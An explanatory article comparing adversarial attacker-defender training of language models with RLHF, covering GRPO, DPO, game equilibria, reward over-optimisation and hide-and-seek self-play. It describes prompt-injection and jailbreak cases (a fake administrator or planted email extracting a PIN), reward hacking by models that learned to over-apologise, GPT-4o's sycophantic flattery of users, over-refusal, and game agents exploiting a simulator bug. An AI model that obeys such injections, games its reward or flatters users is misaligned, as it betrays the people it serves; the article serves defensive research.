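# Training attacker and defender models against each other, and how this differs from preference-based RLHF

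## What attackers, defenders and training signals are

Adversarial co-training trains two machine-learning models against each other. The attacker learns to write inputs that make the defender fail, while the defender learns to respond safely to those inputs and still do the task its user gave it. Researchers and AI companies apply the method to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and software agents, mainly to make them harder to manipulate. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, trace the idea to the generative adversarial network of 2014, in which one network produces fake images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves as the other does.

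Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the more familiar way to shape an assistant's behaviour, trains a single model to score well on a learned prediction of human preference. RLHF and attacker-defender training usually use the same algorithms to update a model based on its score.

### How a score changes a language model

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several responses to a prompt, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less. Supervised fine-tuning instead raises the probability of examples that someone has already written.

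A harmless case from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, shows the arithmetic. An assistant has a system message, a standing instruction from whoever runs it, that forbids it to reveal the PIN 1234. A user asks for the PIN. Suppose the model answers four times, keeps the secret three times and gives it away once, and the trainer pays 1 for each safe response and 0 for the leak. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use for both attacker and defender, each response then gets an "advantage":

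A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so each safe response has an advantage of about +0.58 and the leak has an advantage of about −1.73. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the safe responses and lowers the probability of those in the leak, weighted by the advantage. Most such methods add a KL penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from a reference model's output probabilities, which keeps the model fairly close to where it started.

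If all four responses earn the same reward, σ is zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues then set the advantage to zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens with attacks that the defender always withstands and with attacks that it never withstands. The defender learns from prompts that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and these become less informative as it improves. The attacker has a similar problem, because it has no successes to learn from against a defender that it never beats.

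### The request for a PIN and the terms around it

The user's plain request for the PIN is a seed prompt, the starting text that the attacker rewrites. The attacker might turn it into a message that appears to come from an administrator. The defender is the assistant that reads the message, and a judge decides who won. Guo and colleagues attach a small Python program to each task as its judge; for the PIN, a program can search the response for the digits. Most harms are harder to check, and the researchers left jailbreaks out of their dataset because a program cannot grade them objectively. Others who do train on jailbreaks use a classifier or another language model as the judge. The judge usually stays fixed during training.

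A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source without the authority to give them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the system message, from indirect ones, in which the text sits in material the assistant fetches, such as a web page or a tool's output. The false administrator's message is a direct injection. If the user had asked for a summary of the day's email, and one email told the assistant to send the PIN to a stranger, that email would be an indirect injection and the user would be its victim.

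A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its training taught it to withhold. For example, if a developer trained an assistant never to hand out PINs and there is no system message, a reworded request that extracts one is a jailbreak. The boundary between jailbreaks and injections is not sharp, because a developer can also put a safety policy in the system message, and a jailbreak then violates the same ordering of authority as an injection. However, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) points out that jailbreaks aim at seriously unsafe output, while an indirect injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even a reply in another language. No single judge covers all the goals an injection can have.

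If the system message no longer makes the PIN confidential, an assistant that still refuses to give it is over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program, and is refused because of the wording. The training signal has to penalize over-refusal because an assistant that refuses everything never leaks a PIN. Guo and colleagues include tasks on which refusal counts as failure. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, also have the attacker rewrite benign seed prompts to look suspicious, and reward it if the defender refuses them.

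The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the defender fails. The two rates can differ widely when the attacker gets many attempts per scenario. If each attempt at the PIN has a 1% chance, an attacker with one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and an attacker with 392 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate had drawn 392 responses per request and the other method one. In their own experiment, they reached 83% on a small Llama 2 chat model without a jailbreak, by sampling 50 responses to each plain request at a setting that makes the output more random. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces the system that Wallace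 and colleagues describe, counts scenarios when it compares the attacker with people and averages over attempts when it compares successive defenders.

Errors by the judge also distort the measured success rate. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate then averages tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the outputs of each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mix of missed and false successes differs between the systems. The problem is probably worse in training than in testing, since the judge's verdict is also the reward and a model can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes regularly.

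### What holds still and what moves

Researchers combine these parts in four main arrangements. The seed prompts and the judge usually stay the same throughout, so the arrangements differ in which model learns and what the attacks can respond to.

| Arrangement | Attacker | Defender | Attacks late in training fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | Does not take part | Learns | Whatever model they worked on beforehand |
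| Frozen defender | Learns | Holds still | One unchanging defender |
| Alternating rounds | Learns while the defender holds still | Learns while the attacker holds still | The defender as the last round left it |
| Simultaneous training | Learns | Learns from the same games | The defender as it now is |

A fixed set of attacks can be strong at the start. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) took a role-play jailbreak for each of 200 harmful behaviours and generated replacements until more than 90% of the training behaviours had an attack that worked on the undefended model. But the set could not adapt to the trained defender. Wallace and colleagues see this as the general weakness of fixed sets: they are limited in size, and models quickly overfit to their patterns while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

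Developers can also train an attacker against a frozen defender to find the defender's weaknesses, and the attacks can later become training data. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a model that learns to trick ChatGPT and is rewarded both for succeeding and for trying attacks that differ from its past ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues train their attacker against a frozen GPT-4.1, partly to give it a head start, because otherwise the defender tends to dominate once both models are learning.

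In alternating rounds, the attacker and defender take turns training. In *MART* (2023), an early example, the attacker writes new prompts aimed at the current target model, the target trains on them, and the cycle repeats. It used fine-tuning on selected responses and left reinforcement learning for later work. The experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) updates the attacker twice for each defender update, for totals of 24 and 12. A companion run starts from the same models and gives the attacker the same 24 updates but never updates the defender, so a difference between the two runs is evidence mainly about the effect of the defender's updates. Within a round, the model being trained faces a fixed opponent, which is an ordinary training problem. The drawback, according to Liu and colleagues, is that attackers overfit to obsolete exploits while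 defenders lag behind.

In simultaneous training, both models learn from the same game. Wallace and colleagues let the attacker test drafts on a defender and submit one. The defender then resumes its task with the attack in place. A check on each side determines the rewards, and reinforcement learning updates both models. The meaning of "self-play" varies between papers. Liu and colleagues use it for one model playing both roles, while Wallace and colleagues use it for an attacker that trains alongside a group of separate defenders. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two separate models jointly but does not count this as self-play.

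Adversarial co-training covers alternating rounds and simultaneous training. The set-up of Guo and colleagues falls just outside it because the attacker's parameters never change. Before each training step, the attacker proposes a message, tests it on the current defender and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries. The attacks get harder over training because the feedback comes from an improving defender. Zong and colleagues reserve the term co-evolution for systems in which both parts change and each keeps reshaping what the other faces, which excludes a frozen attacker. Attacks can therefore adapt to the defender without a learning attacker, so in a fair test, co-training has to beat a frozen attacker with the same access to the defender.

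### A game with two attacks and two defences

Game theory has terms for two learners with opposed rewards. Suppose the attacker can get the PIN only by posing as an administrator or by putting the request inside a story. The defender can guard against only one of these at a time. The invented entries below give the attacker's successes per 100 attempts.

| | Defender guards against impersonation | Defender guards against stories |
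|---|---|---|
| Attacker impersonates | 0 | 60 |
| Attacker tells a story | 30 | 0 |

If the defender's payoff is the attacker's payoff with a minus sign, the game is zero-sum. A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the opponent. When the defender always guards against impersonation, the attacker's best response is the story, which earns 30 instead of 0. The defender's best response to stories is to guard against them, but then impersonation earns the attacker 60. The defender then does better by guarding against impersonation again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

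Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each choice, and a language model that samples its output is in effect playing one. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of mixed strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing its own alone. He also proves that a mixed strategy is a best response only if every choice it plays with positive probability earns the maximum available payoff, so all those choices earn the same. This makes equilibria easy to find in small games.

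Suppose the attacker impersonates with probability p and tells stories otherwise. Per 100 attempts, the defender allows 30(1 − p) successes if it guards against impersonation and 60p if it guards against stories. These are equal at p = 1/3. Now suppose the defender guards against impersonation with probability q and against stories otherwise. The attacker gets 60(1 − q) successes by impersonating and 30q by telling stories, which are equal at q = 2/3. At these probabilities, every choice yields 20 successes per 100 attempts, so neither side can do better by switching. The attacker uses impersonation, its more damaging attack, only a third of the time because the defender mostly guards against it.

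An equilibrium at which the attacker still succeeds 20 times in 100 is hardly safe. Equilibrium means only that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, given the choices it has. If the defender could also refuse every message, the attacker would earn zero in both rows. The defender would then always refuse, making the assistant useless. To prevent this, Bullwinkel and colleagues mix benign requests into the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them, while Wallace and colleagues reward the defender for finishing its original task. These added rewards can mean that the game is no longer zero-sum. For example, if the assistant protects the PIN but never delivers the email summary, neither side earns a reward.

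Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many choices has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, a theorem covered in the textbook *Game Theory* (2015). For two-player zero-sum games, *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) also shows that the payoff under optimal play, called the value of the game, is the same whichever player commits to a mixed strategy first, and that a computer can find an equilibrium efficiently from the payoff table. For two language models, that table is too large to write out, because its rows would be all the texts an attacker could produce. Training instead samples a few entries at a time and adjusts both models in small steps, which are not guaranteed to lead to an equilibrium.

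A fixed set of attacks gives the defender the same few inputs throughout training, whereas a learning attacker keeps producing hard inputs that the defender has not seen. These new inputs depend on what the defender has just learned.

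## RLHF: one model trained on a learned preference score

Preference-based RLHF trains one language model, with no attacker, on prompts collected beforehand. A reward model gives each of the language model's answers a score meant to predict how much people would like it, and that score is the reward in training. In the simplest version, the reward model is trained once on people's preferences and does not change while the language model trains.

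### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning on good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which this model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Picking an answer is often easier than writing a good one. However, the choice shows only which answer the labeller preferred, and reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer.

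The usual way to get that number is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and assumes that

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. People prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point, and 95% of the time when it is 3. The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. The loss for a comparison is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the loser 1 point higher.

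The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change them. A high score therefore means only that people would probably choose that answer over others to the same prompt, and those others could all be unsafe.

### How far the model moves from its starting point

The language model π now trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

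where π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the trained model gives. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

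This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the curt answer 0 and the helpful one 1. At β = 0.5, the curt answer's weight is 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the helpful answer's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the helpful answer's probability rises to about 45%. At β = 0.1, the helpful answer's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 and its probability is above 99.9%.

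At β = 0.5, the optimal model still gives the worse answer more than half the time, because moving further from the starting model would add more penalty than reward. Giving the helpful answer every time would bring a reward of 1, but the KL divergence would be 2.30 nats, a penalty of 1.15 after multiplying by β, for a net of −0.15. Giving it 45% of the time brings a reward of 0.45 and a penalty of about 0.20, for a net of 0.25. Leaving the model unchanged would give a net of 0.10.

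The exponential applies equally to errors in the reward and real differences in quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, which the reference model produces 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious score that favours the third answer enough to give it the highest reward, even though it is the worst. The reward model still ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound on ordinary output. If the third answer's reward were 0.1 higher than the best answer's, training at β = 0.02 would raise the odds of producing the third answer rather than the best one from 2:49 to about 6:1.

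### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the sampling and the separate reward model, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). They rearranged the solution to give the reward in terms of the model:

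r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels, and the prediction of human choices depends only on the language model's own probabilities. In the example with β = 0.5, the helpful answer rose from 10% to 45%, a log ratio of about 1.51, and the curt one fell from 90% to 55%, a log ratio of about −0.49. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by β gives 1, the example's original reward gap.

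DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For each pair it minimises

−log σ(β log(π(winner|x) / π_ref(winner|x)) − β log(π(loser|x) / π_ref(loser|x)))

The DPO update raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one, and it is larger when the model currently ranks the loser above the winner. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF if Bradley–Terry describes the preferences correctly. With limited data the two methods can produce different models, partly because PPO keeps sampling new answers while DPO usually works through a fixed batch. The DPO loss needs only pairs with a winner and a loser, so AdvGame, a later system, can use losses of this family in an attacker–defender game.

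### What is fixed, and what follows from it

In a single round of RLHF, the prompt dataset, the reward model and the reference model all stay fixed while the model trains. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, in the training objective, only the term for the model being trained depends on the parameters that training adjusts.

The answers do change, though, because the language model samples new ones as it learns. The reward model therefore has to score text that differs more and more from the text that the labellers compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why accuracy on the labelled comparisons is then not enough. Optimisation pushes the language model towards answers whose scores are too high, so the reward model must also be reliable on the answers that optimisation will reach. In this respect, RLHF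 already contains something like an adversary, since training leads the language model to whatever the reward model overrates. Nobody intends this, and the reward model is not updated in response.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to keep apologising, and the training run collapsed.

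### Reward over-optimisation

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised language models against these smaller reward models. The gold model could also score the results, so they could compare the score that training was maximising with the score it was supposed to improve.

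The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. So by the time the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak (e² times), all of the improvement has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons pushed the decline back. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

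Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL divergence and worked much like stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They attribute most of the decline to the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar text. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. They also say that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

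DPO has the same problem even though it drops the separate reward model. It still learns an implicit reward from a limited set of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the same curve fitted DPO and related methods well. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, finds the pattern across RLHF, DPO and methods that only select among a model's answers.

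What the older work left open was how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

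√(min{log M, K})

The expected value of the best of N random draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log N. M comparisons give the trainer information about at most 2M answers, and K nats of divergence allow about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. The smaller of 2M and e^K limits how much useful selection is possible. A trainer should therefore let K grow in step with log M, because a smaller K leaves information unused and a larger one risks optimising errors.

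The tests of how the gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, with M between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish very quickly. If the gain were simply proportional to √(log M), raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. The tests selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, without training that model or using human labels.

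### Iterated RLHF

Developers can update the reward model as training proceeds. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated both the reward model and the assistant roughly every week with new human comparisons. This is called iterated, or online, RLHF. The labellers compare answers from the latest model, so if it has started to apologise constantly, they can rate those answers lower and the next reward model can learn from their ratings.

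Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, should raise the final gold score by b·d·log k if the total distance d stays the same. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Going from one round to two would then add 0.69·b·d, and going from three to four only 0.29·b·d.

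Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment over four rounds, again with a larger reward model standing in for the labellers. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive beyond that point. The best results came from keeping the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original fine-tuned version each time. Models that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier over-optimisation. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. The language model had only 410 million parameters, so the exact amounts may not apply to large assistants.

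In that experiment, the answers and reward models changed between rounds, but the pool of prompts did not. Developers can change the prompts as well. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers attacked the model they were training before the second and third rounds and added what they found to the prompts. Successful attacks included role-play scenarios and harmful instructions hidden among several commands. This closely resembles the alternating rounds of adversarial co-training, since the new prompts reflect the current model's weaknesses. However, the attacks came from the researchers' red teaming rather than from an attacker model trained on its successes, and the prompts stayed the same within each round.

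The prompts and the reward model stay fixed within one round of RLHF, but developers can choose to change them between rounds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

New feedback helps a reward model predict what people choose, but people may choose answers that are bad for them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

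OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update it discusses added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

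The checks before release had much the same weakness. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests of behaviour looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But no test used for release decisions measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier statement on the withdrawal, lists changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy among the planned remedies.

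The GPT-4o update is a deployed example of optimising an imperfect measure of what people want. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model was correct by definition, so the learned reward could fail only by predicting its scores badly. The GPT-4o update seems to have involved a different problem, a mismatch between people's labels and their real intentions. Gao and colleagues listed this as a separate source of over-optimisation that their set-up could not capture. OpenAI's explanation covers several changes made together, so it is weaker evidence about any one of them than a controlled experiment would be.

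### Preference scores, rubrics and programs in 2026

By 2026, preference scores were one of several kinds of reward in common use. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RLHF from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding. For open-ended tasks, developers also use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges an answer against each criterion, and the trainer combines the results into one number, whose quality depends heavily on the judge.

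*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training without a conventional reward model. Simple rules or test cases score the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, DeepSeek uses rubrics and a "generative reward model", which reasons about an answer before judging it, instead of a reward model trained on large numbers of human annotations. The language model being trained also serves as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek says this gives robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations. The source of the reward therefore changes during training, even though there is no opponent.

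One company's report cannot show how far the others have gone. OpenAI's 2025 account says its rewards reflect several things, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, which suggests a mixture. The categories also overlap. *C2* (2026) uses ordinary preference comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics and a judge that decides whether to trust each rubric. The rubric generator learns by DPO, and the judge is rewarded partly for picking the answer that the preference data marks as better. Human preferences can therefore still shape the reward in a system without a Bradley–Terry reward model.

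Replacing the learned preference score with a program or a rubric changes how a developer scores answers, but it doesn't add an attacker. The prompts can still come from the same dataset.

### Self-play without an attacker

Some preference methods have two players, and several have "self-play" in their names. Both players answer the same prompt and compete to give the preferred answer. Neither player's output becomes the other's input.

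One motive for them is that Bradley–Terry cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* how a circle can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally common types of people compare three answers. One type always prefers the second answer to the first, another the first to the third, and the last the third to the second. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. Across the population, each answer then wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two-thirds of its comparisons with the other.

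No set of scores can reproduce this. If the first type is slightly rarer than the others, the fitted reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a model that maximises reward alone will give that answer every time. Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people would choose. They then look for the Nash equilibrium of a game in which a player wins when its answer is preferred. In this example, the equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time. The comparison is somewhat harsh on RLHF as people use it, because with a KL penalty such a small difference in reward would barely move the model from its starting point.

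To find the equilibrium, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* generates one answer from the current model and another from an opponent, and uses the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward. In one version, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the initial one. The paper proves that Nash-MD converges for an idealised model that stores a separate probability for every answer, and tests practical versions on text summarisation. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later proved convergence for a more realistic kind of model and applied its method to language models.

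*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents SPPO, which trains each new model against the model from the previous round. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a small preference model called PairRM estimates how often each would win, and fine-tuning makes the likely winners more probable. The researchers used only 60,000 prompts, all from a public dataset. A version of Mistral 7B trained this way won 28.53% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, after a correction for answer length. SPPO's successor, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the strength of each preference according to how similar the two answers are in meaning, but an existing reward model still determines the winners.

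Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) uses no judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with prompts that already have human-written answers and have the previous version of the model answer them too. They train the new version to prefer the human answers, using a loss much like DPO's, and it then becomes the next opponent. With 50,000 prompts, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. In theory, the process stops when the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, so the human data limits how much the model can improve.

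In all of these methods, a better opponent makes it harder to win on a given prompt but doesn't make the prompt itself harder. None of the methods rewards a player for finding prompts that the other handles badly. If the dataset contains no message from someone posing as an administrator and asking for a PIN, neither player will see one, however many rounds they play.

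## Hide-and-seek and Go: what competing agents learn in games

In many games, unlike the preference contests above, one player's moves change the problem the other has to solve. Researchers trained competing agents in such games well before they tried it with language models. In hide-and-seek, two teams learned skills nobody had asked for. A Go program that trained by playing itself became far stronger than any human, but it loses to an attacker that amateurs can beat.

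### An arms race with boxes and ramps

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the hide-and-seek experiment, run at OpenAI in a simulated physical world. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps, and the walls and rooms changed from game to game. An agent could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96 (40%), which gave the hiders time to prepare.

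After the preparation phase, the hiders' reward at each step was 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers' reward was the opposite. Agents that strayed too far from the play area lost 10, but the reward didn't depend directly on boxes or ramps. The agents learned with PPO, an algorithm also common in RLHF. They trained by self-play, with one model playing both sides, although each agent acted only on what it could observe. Agents with separate parameters went through the same stages but needed more games.

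At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build forts by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers had learned to move a ramp up to the fort and climb in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end here, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building anything.

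This is an autocurriculum, a sequence of tasks that competing learners set for each other by improving. Before the hiders could build forts, the seekers had little reason to use a ramp. Once the forts worked, a seeker on the ground earned −1 at almost every step, while one that happened to get over the wall earned more. The hiders' progress created the differences in reward that reinforcement learning needs, so no designer had to plan for ramps to come after forts.

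The box riding was possible because a quirk of the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held it could therefore make the box move. Competition rewards whatever wins under the rules as the designers implemented them, so hiders in some runs also left the play area altogether, shielding themselves with boxes.

An autocurriculum can also fail to start or stop producing new strategies. The default run took 34 hours to reach the ramp defence, while runs with batches a quarter of the size or smaller never converged. When the layouts varied less, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes only ran around using boxes as moving shields. Baker and colleagues doubt that more training would produce further strategies, because the environment allows a limited number.

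The agents' rewards are a poor guide to how much they have learned. Both teams can improve while their rewards stay level. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter the box riding, probably because one or two hiders often lacked the time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the agents five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with untrained agents and with agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations.

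The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished with higher rewards on three of the five tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. The last task, building a shelter around a cylinder, closely resembles the fort building they had practiced over millions of games, but they learned it slightly more slowly than untrained agents and reached the same final reward.

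Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily, and that the gains came from reusing the network's representations of objects and positions. The differences were small, and most tasks had only three training runs, but the results are still a reason to test a defender outside the game in which it learned.

### Why training against the latest opponent can go in circles

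Each new strategy in hide-and-seek mostly added to the earlier ones. For example, hiders that lock the ramps away still need a fort. In rock-paper-scissors, each counter-strategy replaces the previous one, so a learner can win every round of training without getting any better.

Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player is the best response to the version before it. If version 1 always plays rock, then version 2 always plays paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, but version 4 is identical to version 1. The attacker and defender in the PIN game can cycle in the same way, from impersonation to stories and back.

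One remedy is to train each version against the average of all earlier versions, a procedure known since 1951 as fictitious play. After rock and paper, the next version faces each of them half the time. Paper scores 1 against rock and 0 against paper, averaging 1/2. Scissors averages 0 and rock −1/2, so version 3 plays paper again instead of moving on to scissors. The table continues the calculation, with ties going to the newer option.

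| Version | Trained against the latest version | Trained against the average of all earlier versions | Most that an opponent can win per game against the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | Rock | 1/7 |

The last column applies to the mixture of versions in the column before it. This mixture approaches the Nash equilibrium, which is to play each option a third of the time. The individual versions don't get any stronger. Version 7, for example, always plays rock and would lose every game to paper. A developer who uses this method therefore has to keep the old versions or train one model to imitate the whole mixture.

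*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes policy-space response oracles, a method that gives the developer more control over the mixture of opponents. Each player starts with a single policy, or way of playing, that chooses moves at random. In each round, the method simulates games between the available policies to fill in a payoff table, then uses the table to choose a mixture of opponents. It trains a new policy by reinforcement learning to beat that mixture and adds it to the available policies. Training only against the latest opponent is the special case in which the mixture gives that opponent all the weight.

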